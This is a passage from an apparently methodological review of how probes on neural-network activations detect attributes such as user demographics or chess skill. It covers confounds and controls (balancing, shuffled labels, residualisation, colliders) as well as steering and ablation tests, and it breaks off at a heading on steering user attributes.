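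Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, probed for the type of thinking that an educational question requires, on a six-level scale from recalling facts to creating something new. Probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for word counts, 62% for sentence embeddings and 16.7% for guessing. They closed 63% of the gap between word counts and perfect accuracy. The questions came from two collections, one of student queries and one of multiple-choice questions. The study balanced the six levels, but if some levels came mostly from one collection, recognising the collection would help a probe.

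Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) went further in *Structured but Silent* by testing both the probes and the baselines on misleading text. Their probes predicted three things about a request to a chatbot: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing beyond looking something up, and whether it changes anything in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if all three parts were right. One of the misleading requests, about a report titled "Current Stock", sounds as if it requires a live inventory check but already contains the answer.

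| Test set | Llama 3.1 probe | Best text baseline | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0.57 |
| Misleading requests | 60.5% | 38.6% | 0.36 |

The probe's lead over the baselines grew from 8 to 22 points, which is good evidence that it used more than the surface cues available to them. But its accuracy fell by 34 points and its share of the headroom shrank, so the misleading wording affected it too. Choo and colleagues trained the baselines on the same 1,600 requests as the probes, which makes the comparison fair. For the ordinary requests, they calculated confidence intervals by resampling the differences between methods on the same test items, keeping related requests together. The same approach would work for probes and baselines tested on the same people.

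These three studies probe for properties of a text, not of its author. A similar stress test for age could use conversations in which older users ask about video games and younger users ask about pensions.

### Real conversations

Neplenbroek and colleagues probed two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, on conversations with real people. One dataset, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The other is the English part of the Community Alignment Dataset, with participants from India and the United States. The probes used the last token of each conversation, and the cross-validation kept each participant's conversations in the same fold.

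The scores were far lower than on role-played conversations. With all classes included, macro F1 peaked at around 0.4. With four classes, always guessing one that makes up half of the data gives only 0.17. With two classes of equal size, the best scores were around 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. But the two classes were often extremes, and leaving out the middle makes any signal look stronger, as with the chess players. In PRISM, for example, the probes for age compared people aged 18 to 24 with those aged 55 and over. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

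Neplenbroek and colleagues also examined what influences a model's advice. They added questions to the end of each conversation, such as what salary the user should ask for, and recorded three models' answers. The average recommended salary differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, even where the difference was statistically significant. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

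Topic explained more of this variation than demographics did. In the Community Alignment Dataset, a regression on topics, demographics and features of the language accounted for 78% of the variance in Llama's salary recommendations, and topics had the most weight. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, while conversations about budgets or job searches led to lower ones. In PRISM, the team compared pairs of users by group and topic. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users.

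| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Discussing different topics added $173 to $184 to the difference, while belonging to different groups added only $3 to $14. Most of the variation remained even between users with the same topic and group, partly because PRISM has only 22 broad topics.

Topic can produce differences between groups even if the model has no estimate of who the user is. For example, younger users talk about job searches more often, and that alone would slightly lower their salary recommendations on average. When the team added topic to its regressions, the weight of the demographic features fell by a median of 14%, so topic accounts for part of their influence but not most of it.

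In the Community Alignment Dataset, about three quarters of the conversations began with a randomly assigned prompt from a prepared set of 560. The opening topic of those conversations cannot reflect the user's demographics, so its effect on the advice is unlikely to be due to demographics.

### Why the scores are lower on real conversations

One explanation is that the role-played conversations contained cues that real ones lack. The models that wrote them had instructions to make the attribute visible, and word counts were enough to identify it. Real participants had no such instructions, and Neplenbroek and colleagues note that they very rarely stated their demographics. Many of the Community Alignment conversations also had randomly assigned topics, which removed another cue. Fitting a word-count baseline to the real conversations would test this explanation directly, but the study compared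 its probes only with random guessing and with always choosing the largest class.

Alternatively, the ceiling may be low. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may give no sign of their age, so no predictor could do well. The team also asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to guess the participants' attributes from the full PRISM conversations. It beat the largest-class baseline only for gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). For education, its accuracy of 33.0% was no better than random guessing. These results fit a low ceiling but do not establish one, because Kimi had no labelled examples, tended to guess the most common classes, and never guessed that anyone was 55 or older. Any predictor's score is only a lower bound on the ceiling.

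The networks may also not represent these attributes, perhaps because the attributes help little in writing a reply. To support this explanation, a researcher would need conversations that reveal the attribute. If a predictor trained on the text reached 85% and probes on the activations stayed at 70%, the network would have lost the information or stored it in a form that the probes could not use.

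A probe accuracy of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a classifier that uses only word counts sets the floor at 0.65. The probe's accuracy is then halfway from floor to ceiling if the ceiling is 0.75, but only a sixth of the way if the ceiling is 0.95.

The two studies also differ in their models, classes and metrics. Chen and colleagues took activations from a sentence about the attribute, which may have prompted the network to work out an answer it would not otherwise have computed. A cleaner comparison would probe one network at the same position on both kinds of conversation. For now, missing cues and a low ceiling seem more likely explanations than a complete lack of representation, because the probes on real conversations generally beat their baselines in some later layers.

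### From stated attributes to names and occupations

Another way to keep the input from revealing the answer is to train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on another. Garg found that this can lower the score of a baseline that uses only the wording, without lowering the probe's score. Such a baseline, trained on true and false comparisons of numbers, scored 0.49 on true and false translations, about chance, while published probes trained and tested in the same way reached 0.97.

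Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used this design for attributes of users. They wrote 2,500 messages in which users stated their gender, race and social class, and trained linear probes on the activations of four language models. Each message also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "rich". Probes on the three larger models had an AUROC above 0.98 on stated attributes.

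They then tested the same probes on messages that gave only a name or an occupation. For Magistral, a French model, the AUROC was 0.989 for the gender usually associated with a first name in US census records, and 0.984 for whether a surname was more typical of Black or White Americans. For occupations, the probes' gender estimates had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in each job across the three larger models. Their class estimates correlated less closely with wages, at 0.40 to 0.70.

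A word-count baseline trained on the stated attributes would have little basis for predicting gender from a new name. The link between the name and the gender must therefore come mainly from the network, which makes this result stronger evidence than a high score on role-played conversations. It also makes it less likely that the low scores on real conversations come from a general inability to represent such attributes, although the two studies used different models.

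The test messages did not come from real people, so it is less clear what the probes detect. The labels were population statistics, so the scores measure how well the network's associations match those statistics, not how often it is right about individuals. In the one model whose training data are public, the gender estimates for occupations also correlated at 0.80 with how often women held those jobs in the training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe these associations as stereotypes.

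A user's occupation, such as nurse, is legitimate evidence if a researcher claims only that a network associates nurses with women. It could be a confound if the claim is that the network has estimated that user's gender, because the probe might respond to the associations of the word "nurse" even if the network hasn't linked them to the user. Older, simpler word vectors also contain associations with gender, race and class. A useful baseline would therefore train and test a probe in the same way on the network's own input-layer word vectors. Conditional probing could show whether later layers add anything to those vectors.

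Testing the probe on users who do not fit the stereotype would be more direct. If 90% of nurses are women, a probe that classes every nurse as a woman is right about 90% of them and wrong about every male nurse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked that the probes could separate the user's attributes from those of other people in the message, but this does not test cases where the user's own cues conflict. A researcher could write a message in which a nurse mentions being a father. If the probe still classes the user as a woman, it is detecting the occupation rather than an estimate of the user's gender.

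## Separating the attribute from a measured confound

A male nurse is a useful test case for a gender probe because most nurses are women, so a probe that relied on occupation would tend to misclassify him. Every method of separating an attribute from a measured confound relies on such cases. The methods differ in how they use these cases and in how they fail when there are few of them.

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 chess games, each by a different player, the activations come from the end of each game. The attribute is the player's skill, and the confound is the game's length.

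| | Long games | Short games |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled players | 400 | 100 |
| Unskilled players | 100 | 400 |

A probe that uses only game length, predicting "skilled" for long games and "unskilled" for short ones, is right for 800 of the 1,000 games. Each class has 500 players, so the probe's balanced accuracy is also 80%, and making the classes equal in size does not remove this confound.

### Scoring within levels of the confound

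The easiest check is to score the unchanged probe separately on long and short games. Within each group, the length-only probe predicts the same label for every player, so its plain accuracy is still 80% but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Even balanced accuracy can miss a real signal. Suppose the activations also contain a sign of skill that is right 70% of the time, whatever the length. As in the earlier example of topic and age, a probe trained on all 1,000 games predicts from length whenever the two cues conflict, so its balanced accuracy within each length group is still 50%. But among the long games, it gives a higher probability of skill to players who show the sign. The signal therefore shows up in the AUROC within that group, which is 0.70.

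*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) tested whether body-mass index (BMI) could explain how well neural networks identify a patient's race from X-rays. BMI alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55. Within groups of patients with similar BMI, the networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99, so BMI explains little of their success.

Levels that are too broad leave part of the confound in place. Suppose game lengths are normally distributed in each class, with equal spread and means one standard deviation apart. A probe that reads the exact length has an AUROC of 0.76. If the researcher divides the games into long and short at the midpoint, the same probe still has an AUROC of 0.66 within each half, because even among the long games, skilled players' games tend to be longer.

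Narrowing the levels or adding a confound requires more people. Three confounds with four levels each give 64 combinations, or 128 groups once the researcher separates skilled from unskilled players. A dataset of 1,000 people would average about eight per group.

Sometimes one of the groups is almost empty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes this problem in probes that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. Many datasets combine easy questions about the period before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events. The model gets most of the easy questions right and most of the later ones wrong, so a probe could succeed by detecting a recent year in the question.

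Kazei filled the gap with 153 obscure questions about earlier events, of which the model Qwen3-1.7B answered only a third correctly. Among all 296 pre-cutoff questions, the best probe was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline that used only features of the prompt. This difference was within the variation between folds. On the obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the baseline. These results give little evidence that this model's activations contain more information about correctness than the question does. The result does not apply to all models, since Llama 3.2 3B had margins of 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

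### Balancing the groups

Another option is to make skill and length independent by cutting every group in the table to 100 games. The length-only probe then scores 50%, but this discards 600 of the 1,000 games. Matching, which pairs each skilled player with an unskilled player whose game is about as long, gives the same result here, with 100 long pairs and 100 short pairs, or 400 games.

A researcher who balances only the test set doesn't need to discard any games. Averaging the four groups' accuracies weights the groups equally, and the length-only probe again gets 50%. If the error rate is similar in every group, this average is as precise as the accuracy measured on a balanced sample of 640 games.

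Balancing the training set as well stops a new probe from relying on length, so it can find the cue that correctly indicates skill 70% of the time.

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, tested how group sizes affect this kind of confound. They trained networks on medical images from different hospitals, with one hospital's images making up 90% of the smaller class and 10% of the larger one. They kept the smaller class at 100 images and varied the size of the larger one. Average accuracy over the four groups was lowest when the classes were equal in size, rose when the larger class was moderately bigger, and fell again when it was 30 times the size of the smaller one.

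The larger dataset has more images that go against the link between hospital and class, which helps explain the rise. There are only 20 such images when each class has 100, but 110 when the larger class has 1,000. Discarding data to equalise the classes can therefore remove the images from which a classifier would learn to ignore the confound.

Numerical confounds are harder to balance, and the choice of which people to discard can distort the score. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone predicted gender with an F1 of about 0.8. To control for brain size, they discarded people until it was no longer significantly correlated with gender. This removed 46% of the people from one analysis and 40% from another.

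Discarding people to weaken the confound raised the score in many of the analyses, even though less data and a weaker confound should both have lowered it. Snoek and colleagues found that the procedure tended to discard people who were hard to classify. In a simulation they selected to show the effect clearly, accuracy rose from 59% to 80%. The classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the others.

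Random selection within the four groups of chess games avoids part of this problem because it cannot favour easy games within a group, but it still changes the population. Players with short games made up a fifth of skilled players before selection and half afterwards, so the new score applies to a population in which skill and game length are unrelated.

### Shuffling labels within levels

A researcher can also keep all the data and change the chance baseline. If the researcher shuffles all 1,000 skill labels together and refits the probe, it scores about 50%, which makes the original 80% look like evidence that the probe detects skill. Shuffling the labels separately among long and short games leaves 400 of the long games labeled "skilled". A probe refitted to these labels can still score 80% by reading length, so a score of 80% on the real labels is no evidence that the probe reads anything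 besides length.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used this control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a language model while it wrote out its reasoning, and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A probe then predicted from the activation whether the copy would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so the probe might have estimated only the activation's position in the reasoning.

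Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position tests how much of a probe's score comes from position, because it preserves each position's success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks for probes trained on the real labels and 0.552 for probes trained on the shuffled labels. The difference, called selectivity, is 0.284, so position accounts for only a small part of the score.

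For data about people, the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole people within each level, as in the earlier test for identity confounding, so the confound must be the same in all of a person's records. Broad levels are a problem here too. If "long" covers games of 40 to 120 moves, shuffling within it breaks the link between skill and exact length, and a probe that detects exact length will beat the control.

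Any such correction is an estimate with its own error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to test whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training, comparing them with questions the model had presumably not seen. Because the two sets also differed in wording, Braun subtracted an estimate of the effect of such differences, then used shuffled labels to judge whether the remainder was significant.

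When Braun recalculated the correction with different random splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the scores from shuffled labels. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Simulations had not revealed the problem because they used the exact variable that made the sets differ, while real text provides only a proxy for it. Researchers who correct for a confound should therefore recompute the correction in every resample.

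### Removing the confound by regression

Residualisation removes from the activations whatever a regression on the confound predicts. For each number in the activation, the researcher fits a line and keeps only what the line does not explain:

h′ = h − (a + bc)

where c is the confound, such as the length of the game, and a and b are the line's constants. The researcher then trains the probe on h′. This works for numerical confounds, uses everyone's data and can handle several confounds at once, but there are several ways for it to go wrong.

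The first is to fit the lines before splitting the data. When Snoek and colleagues did this with the brain scans, many scores fell below chance. In a simulation with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound identical to the label, accuracy was 0%. Fitting a line to the whole dataset forces the corrected numbers to have no overall correlation with the confound. If they correlate positively with it in the training set, they therefore tend to correlate negatively with it in the test set. When the confound and the label are closely related, the probe learns a rule that is reversed in the test data.

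Fitting a and b on only the training people, then applying them to everyone, solved this problem. Scores on the brain scans were then lower than without correction but still above chance. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (2020), which predicted sex from brain activity, also found that this version gave better estimates of performance on new data. Results were mixed when the new data came from a different dataset with a different distribution of the confound.

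*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed that residualisation can add information about the confound to the features, which a nonlinear probe can then use. Suppose the confound is game length, and one feature records whether the player castled, which happened in 62% of long games and 60% of short ones. Subtracting each group's average turns the ones and zeros into 0.38 and −0.62 for long games, and 0.40 and −0.60 for short ones. The original feature revealed almost nothing about length, but a nonlinear probe that can tell these four values apart can now identify exactly which games were long.

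Hamdan and colleagues found this leakage in a study that used speech to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from others. A nonlinear classifier had an AUROC of 0.71. After they removed the effects of age, sex, education and depression score, the AUROC rose to 0.86. Removing only the effect of depression raised it to 0.91. They then shuffled the speech features, which should have made prediction impossible, and removed the effect of depression again. The AUROC was still 0.84, so the classifier was probably detecting depression through the correction.

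*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) also reports slightly better predictions after confound removal and attributes them to leakage. Removing a confound can also improve predictions by uncovering a signal, so the improvement alone doesn't prove leakage. Shuffling the features first, as Hamdan and colleagues did, helps to tell the two apart, though they found that it doesn't detect every case of leakage.

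Linear models showed no leakage, so a linear probe is the safer choice after residualisation. Activations are usually not binary, but features with skewed distributions can leak too. Sparse autoencoder features should be especially vulnerable because most of them are zero, and subtracting a different average from each group turns those zeros into values that identify the group.

A researcher can also leave the activations unchanged and control for length when evaluating the probe. The researcher predicts skill in the test data from length alone, then from length and the probe's output together. If adding the output doesn't improve the prediction, it provides no information about skill beyond what length provides. This resembles conditional probing, except that the second predictor receives the probe's output instead of the whole activation.

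### Changing the correlation or the input

A researcher can also test a fixed probe on data with a different correlation, as in the earlier example of topic and age. If the correlation is reversed, so that 80% of skilled players have short games, the length-only probe scores 20%. Such a test set needs many of the rare cases, so from the 1,000 games a researcher could use all 200 rare games and 50 common ones, for a total of 250.

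Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) resampled test sets in a similar way in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, which examined whether networks that detect disease encode a patient's race and whether they use it. Resampling can give racial groups the same mix of ages and diagnoses, so that these do not account for a difference between the groups. The study also used several other methods, including transfer learning, which reuses a trained network for a new task.

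Later work has found demographic information in many medical networks. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) trained classifiers on the frozen features of disease-detection networks, and these classifiers could predict age, race and sex from several types of image. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) used X-rays from 42,884 patients to compare a general-purpose network with one trained on the same collection of X-rays. The general-purpose network's features differed more by sex and race. Results like these need the same controls as any other probing result, because race may correlate with age, diagnosis or hospital.

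Encoding an attribute also has to be distinguished from using it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) measures whether networks that encode an attribute more strongly also treat patient groups less equally. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the distinction in newer networks.

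Paired inputs differ only in the confound. Klein's test, for example, swapped the gendered words in biographies. The researcher runs both versions through the network and measures how much the probe's output changes. This method doesn't need rare cases, and it gives a result for each person instead of a group average.

It is difficult to change a confound without changing anything else in the input. Cutting the last 20 moves from a chess game shortens it but also removes evidence of skill. Replacing a user's topic changes most of the words. An edited text may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, which could itself change the probe's output. If the output doesn't change, the researcher has ruled out one confound but hasn't shown that the probe detects the attribute.

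Hackstein and Bender reversed the procedure. An algorithm made a small change to an image that flipped the classifier's answer, and a better-trained network, standing in for a human expert, judged whether the true class had changed. If the class had not changed, the classifier was relying on an irrelevant feature. This method can reveal confounds that nobody had thought to list. Training on 1,000 such images with the correct labels also improved the classifiers, raising F1 from 87.8% to 92.0% in one comparison.

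### How control can hide a real signal

Some of these methods weaken a real signal along with the confound. Suppose the activation contains a number that is 1 for skilled players and −1 for unskilled ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number has no direct connection to length, and a probe that uses only this number is 84% accurate in every group. The next table compares this probe with the length-only probe.

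| Method | Length only | Real signal of skill |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 80% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy within each length group | 50% | 84% |
| 100 games in every group | 50% | 84% |
| Correlation reversed | 20% | 84% |
| Refitted to labels shuffled within length groups | 80% | 62% |
| After residualisation | 50% | 71% |

Scoring within levels, balancing, and reversing the correlation all preserve the real signal. The shuffled labels give a control score of 62% because skill predicts length, and length still predicts the shuffled labels. The real score is therefore 22 points above the control score, although the signal is 34 points better than guessing.

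Residualisation lowers the score. Skill and game length have a correlation of 0.6 in this dataset, so the regression subtracts 0.6 from the signal in long games and adds 0.6 in short ones. The average signal for a skilled player with a long game falls from 1 to 0.4, which noise can easily obscure. For a skilled player with a short game, it rises to 1.6, but only 100 players are in that group.

If the attribute and the confound have a correlation of r, linear residualisation leaves 1 − r² of the attribute's variance, which is 64% in the example. With groups of 450, 50, 50 and 450, the correlation is 0.8, so only 36% of the variance remains and the accuracy of the same signal drops to 62%. A low score after residualisation is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the attribute, especially if the correlation was high.

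### Confounds and signs of the attribute

So far the example has treated length as a nuisance, but strong players' games may last longer because the players are strong, for example if they make fewer early blunders. Length is then partly an effect of skill, and removing it removes part of the signal. Alternatively, the skilled players might have come from a tournament with slow games and the unskilled ones from a site with fast games, and slow games might last for more moves. Length would then reflect where the data came from.

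Both explanations can produce the same table, so no statistical method can distinguish them from these counts alone. But if further information shows that skilled players still have longer games when everyone plays under the same time limit, the source of the data does not fully explain the link.

Whether to control for a feature also depends on the claim. Snoek and colleagues treated brain size as a confound because they were studying local differences between men's and women's brains. Someone who only wanted to predict gender would have kept it. Likewise, a researcher who claims that a network can estimate skill from a transcript has no reason to control for length if skill causes it, but one who claims that the network judges the quality of moves has to control for it. When the status of a feature is unclear, reporting the score with and without control lets readers see how much the score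 depends on that feature.

Controlling for the wrong variable can even create a confound. Suppose White's skill and Black's skill are unrelated, with 250 games for each of the four combinations. Equal players each win half of their games, and a skilled player beats an unskilled one 90% of the time. A researcher decides to control for the result by looking only at the games that White won:

| | Black skilled | Black unskilled |
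|---|---|---|
| White skilled | 125 | 225 |
| White unskilled | 25 | 125 |

An unskilled White player who won had probably faced an unskilled opponent. Black is therefore skilled in 36% of the games won by skilled White players, but in only 17% of those won by unskilled ones. Among the games White won, a probe that reads only Black's skill predicts White's skill with a balanced accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% in the full data. The result of a game is a collider, a variable that two others influence, in this case the players' skills. Researchers need to ask what causes a variable before they control for it.

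### Correlations in the network's own training data

Balancing the probe's dataset does not change the network. If player skill and game length were correlated in the network's training games, the network may have learned to represent them as related, in which case its activations will reflect this in any dataset.

In an early experiment, Elazar and Goldberg (2018, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*) separated the two correlations. They trained small networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. In one version of the training data, the tweet author's demographic group was unrelated to the task. In the second, one group wrote 80% of the tweets in one task class, and the other group wrote 80% of the tweets in the other. They trained nonlinear probes to predict the group from the network's activations. The probes' training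 and test data were always balanced, so the task label could not help predict the group.

| Network's task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, balanced network data | Probe accuracy, 80/20 network data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The race labels were estimated from location and dialect, which makes them unusually easy to predict from text. Even so, the same kind of probe found more information about race when race had been useful for the network's task. The increase was large for sentiment and negligible for age. The scores above 50% in the balanced column show that a network can also encode an attribute uncorrelated with its task.

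A probe's response to a confound can come from the probe itself or from the network. In Klein's experiment with surgeons and nurses, the systematic shift mostly disappeared when the probes' training data was balanced, which suggests the shift came from the probes. But suppose a chess network combines game length and the quality of the moves into a single estimate of skill. A probe trained on balanced games would still score above 50%, and its output would still change with length because the network's estimate does. Balancing the probe's data further would not remove this response.

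Elazar and Goldberg also tried to remove the attribute by training the network against an adversary, a second network trained to predict race from the activations. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, which suggested that the information was gone. A new probe with the same design, trained afterwards on the same activations, reached 56%. A confound can therefore still be present when one predictor fails to detect it.

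### Confounds that nobody has measured

The methods above can adjust for a confound only with a measurement of it or an input that varies it, and such measurements are often missing. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on irrelevant features. Most of these corrections required information about which images contained the feature. An automated tool for finding those images worked poorly when the feature was complex or the rare groups were very small. Small groups also made it hard to tell which corrected classifier was best. With only 10 people in a group, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

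A probe's mistakes can suggest what it has learned. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, from an image network's activations. For each object, they then trained a second probe to separate images that the first had wrongly flagged as containing the object from other images without it. The second probe for horses was never given an image of a horse, so it could only have learned features that go with horses, such as typical backgrounds.

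The second probes detected the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The classes were balanced, so guessing would have given 50%. Much of an ordinary probe's score could therefore come from features other than the object. A researcher could do the same with unskilled players whom a probe classes as skilled. The result would be harder to interpret, because some of these players may be just below the cut-off and play nearly as well as the skilled group. Choosing only players far below the cut-off would reduce this problem.

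Researchers can also calculate how strong an unknown confound would have to be. If the two classes are equal in size, a probe that uses only one yes-or-no confound can be right no more often than the confound matches the attribute. To explain Karvonen's score of 90.5%, assuming equal groups, such a confound would have to match the player's rating group in at least 90.5% of cases. Few features of a game are likely to be that closely related to skill, though the opponent's rating could be. Several weaker confounds could also combine, since a majority vote of three independent confounds that each match the attribute 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time.

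Small samples create confounds by chance. Hackstein and Bender calculate that an irrelevant yes-or-no feature, equally likely to be present or absent, has the same value in all n members of a class with probability 2^(1−n). For five people, this is 1 in 16, so among 512 independent features, about 32 would be the same for all five. Adding people to the other class helps reveal that these features are irrelevant, but adding people to the small class is the most direct remedy.

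The strongest protection against a confound is to control it while collecting the data. Assigning topics to users at random, as in many conversations in the Community Alignment Dataset, makes the opening topic independent of age and everything else about the user, measured or not. Chess players could similarly start from assigned positions, against assigned opponents and under the same time limit. Researchers cannot assign age or skill, so the groups will still differ in other ways.

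Comparing each person with themselves at different times removes some of the differences between people. If a chess player's rating rises from 1500 to 2000 over several years, a researcher can test whether the probe's output rises too. Stable traits, such as native language or a lasting preference for certain openings, cannot explain such a rise. The researcher would still have to match the early and late games on anything else that changes along with skill, such as the strength of the player's opponents, because it could also explain the rise.

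## Testing whether the network uses the attribute

A probe can pass every check so far and still detect an attribute that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the next step in the network depends on the activation x only through the weighted sum v·x. An attribute stored along a direction at right angles to v doesn't change that sum, however accurately a probe can detect it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found information that a probe can read from the language model BERT but that BERT probably doesn't use to predict words. A linear probe on the activations BERT uses for prediction could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. After the team removed this information, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Removing information about detailed parts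 of speech cut it to 12.3%. Across six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

Jiao and colleagues suggest a similar gap in the chess network Maia-2, whose activations reveal chess concepts equally well at every rating. They hypothesize that the rating changes how the network uses those concepts to choose a move. Testing such a claim requires intervening on the activations.

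### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a direction p to the activation:

x′ = x + a·p

The number a sets the strength and sign of the change. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose p, for example the probe's weights or the difference between two groups' average activations.
2. Run the network on an input up to the chosen layer.
3. Replace x with x′ and let the remaining layers compute the output.
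4. Compare this output with the one for the same input without steering.

Steering adds ap to the activation x. If the network's next step depends on v·x, steering changes that value by a(v·p), which is zero when p is at right angles to v. Steering changes the output of a probe with weights w by a(w·p), which is never zero when p points along w. Because steering along w changes the probe's output whether or not the network uses the attribute, only a change in the network's own output is evidence that the network uses it.

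Ablation removes a direction instead:

x′ = x − (x·p̂)p̂

Here p̂ is p rescaled to a length of 1. After ablation, every input has the value zero along p̂. Steering tests whether changing the value along this direction is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the network needs that value to produce its output.

### Raising and lowering chess skill

Karvonen followed the skill probes with a steering experiment that used two versions of a skill vector. The first was the probe's weights for high skill minus its weights for low skill. The second was the average activation from 2,000 games by high-rated players minus the average from 2,000 games by low-rated players. The main results use the second version, so they don't directly test the direction the probe used to reach 90.5% accuracy.

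The networks played against Stockfish's weakest setting, either from the standard position or after 20 random moves. The table gives their win rates over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. Karvonen limited Stockfish's search differently in these games, which may be why the unsteered rate is higher than the 64% reported earlier.

| Network and starting position | No steering | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
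|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The large drops from subtracting the vector are weaker evidence than they look, because many disturbances would make a network play worse. Karvonen required more than 98% of the steered networks' moves to be legal, which rules out a complete breakdown, but legal moves can still be bad. The paper doesn't report comparing the skill vector with a random one.

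Improvements are harder to explain as damage. From the standard position, the larger network gained only 2.7 percentage points. This is about three standard errors, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate small gains. The gain after random moves was 26.5 points, which is far too large to explain this way. The probe's own direction had a similar effect after random moves, raising the larger network's win rate to 42.2%.

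In a blog post about the experiment, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen argues that the networks play badly after random moves because they are predicting the moves of weak players. The skill probe supports this, since it classed 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. On this view, adding the vector makes the network predict a stronger player's moves. It restored about half of the larger network's lost performance:

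(43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7) = 0.50

Karvonen could not tell whether the other half was missing because the network performs poorly on unfamiliar positions or because the intervention was too crude.

### Skill or disorder

Another explanation is that the vector represents something like how disordered the position looks. Random moves leave pieces on squares where experienced players rarely put them. In human games, weak players probably reach such positions more often, so disorder would differ between the high-rated and low-rated games and become part of the vector. A network could also learn that bad moves usually follow disordered positions, without estimating anyone's skill.

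This explanation fits all the main results. Adding the vector would make a random position look more orderly, which would help a lot, but it would help little from the standard position, which already looks orderly. Subtracting the vector would make any position look disordered and lead to bad moves. A probe that detected disorder would also classify nearly all the games with random openings as low-skill. Karvonen explains the small gain from the standard position differently, noting that the average rating in the training games was already higher than the network's own level of play.

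A researcher needs games in which skill and disorder don't go together to separate the two explanations. A strong and a weak chess program could each play on from the same set of random and normal openings. The difference between the strong and weak programs' games, averaged over both kinds of opening, gives a skill direction. The difference between games with normal and random openings, averaged over both programs, gives an order direction. The table shows what each explanation predicts for games with random openings.

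| Test | The original vector carries skill | It carries disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original skill probe on both programs' games | Higher output for the strong program | Similar output for both |
| Add the new skill direction | Win rate rises | Little change |
| Add the order direction | Little change | Win rate rises |

The researcher would have to match positions for disorder at the point where the activations come from, because strong play may tidy up a position. The network might also use disorder to estimate skill, since a disordered position is evidence of weak play. In that case, adding the order direction in an early layer would raise the win rate, but ablating the skill direction in later layers should cancel the gain.

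Another test would use positions that both strong and weak human players have reached. If the vector represents skill, adding it should make the strong players' next moves more probable and the weak players' next moves less probable. Both groups moved from the same position, so disorder in the position could not explain which moves became more probable.

The forum post *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* shows why such purpose-built cases matter. It re-examines a component of the chess network Maia-3 that earlier causal tests had identified as a detector of knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. On positions designed to distinguish between possible explanations, the component turned out mainly to suppress pointless knight moves.

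### Steering user attributes

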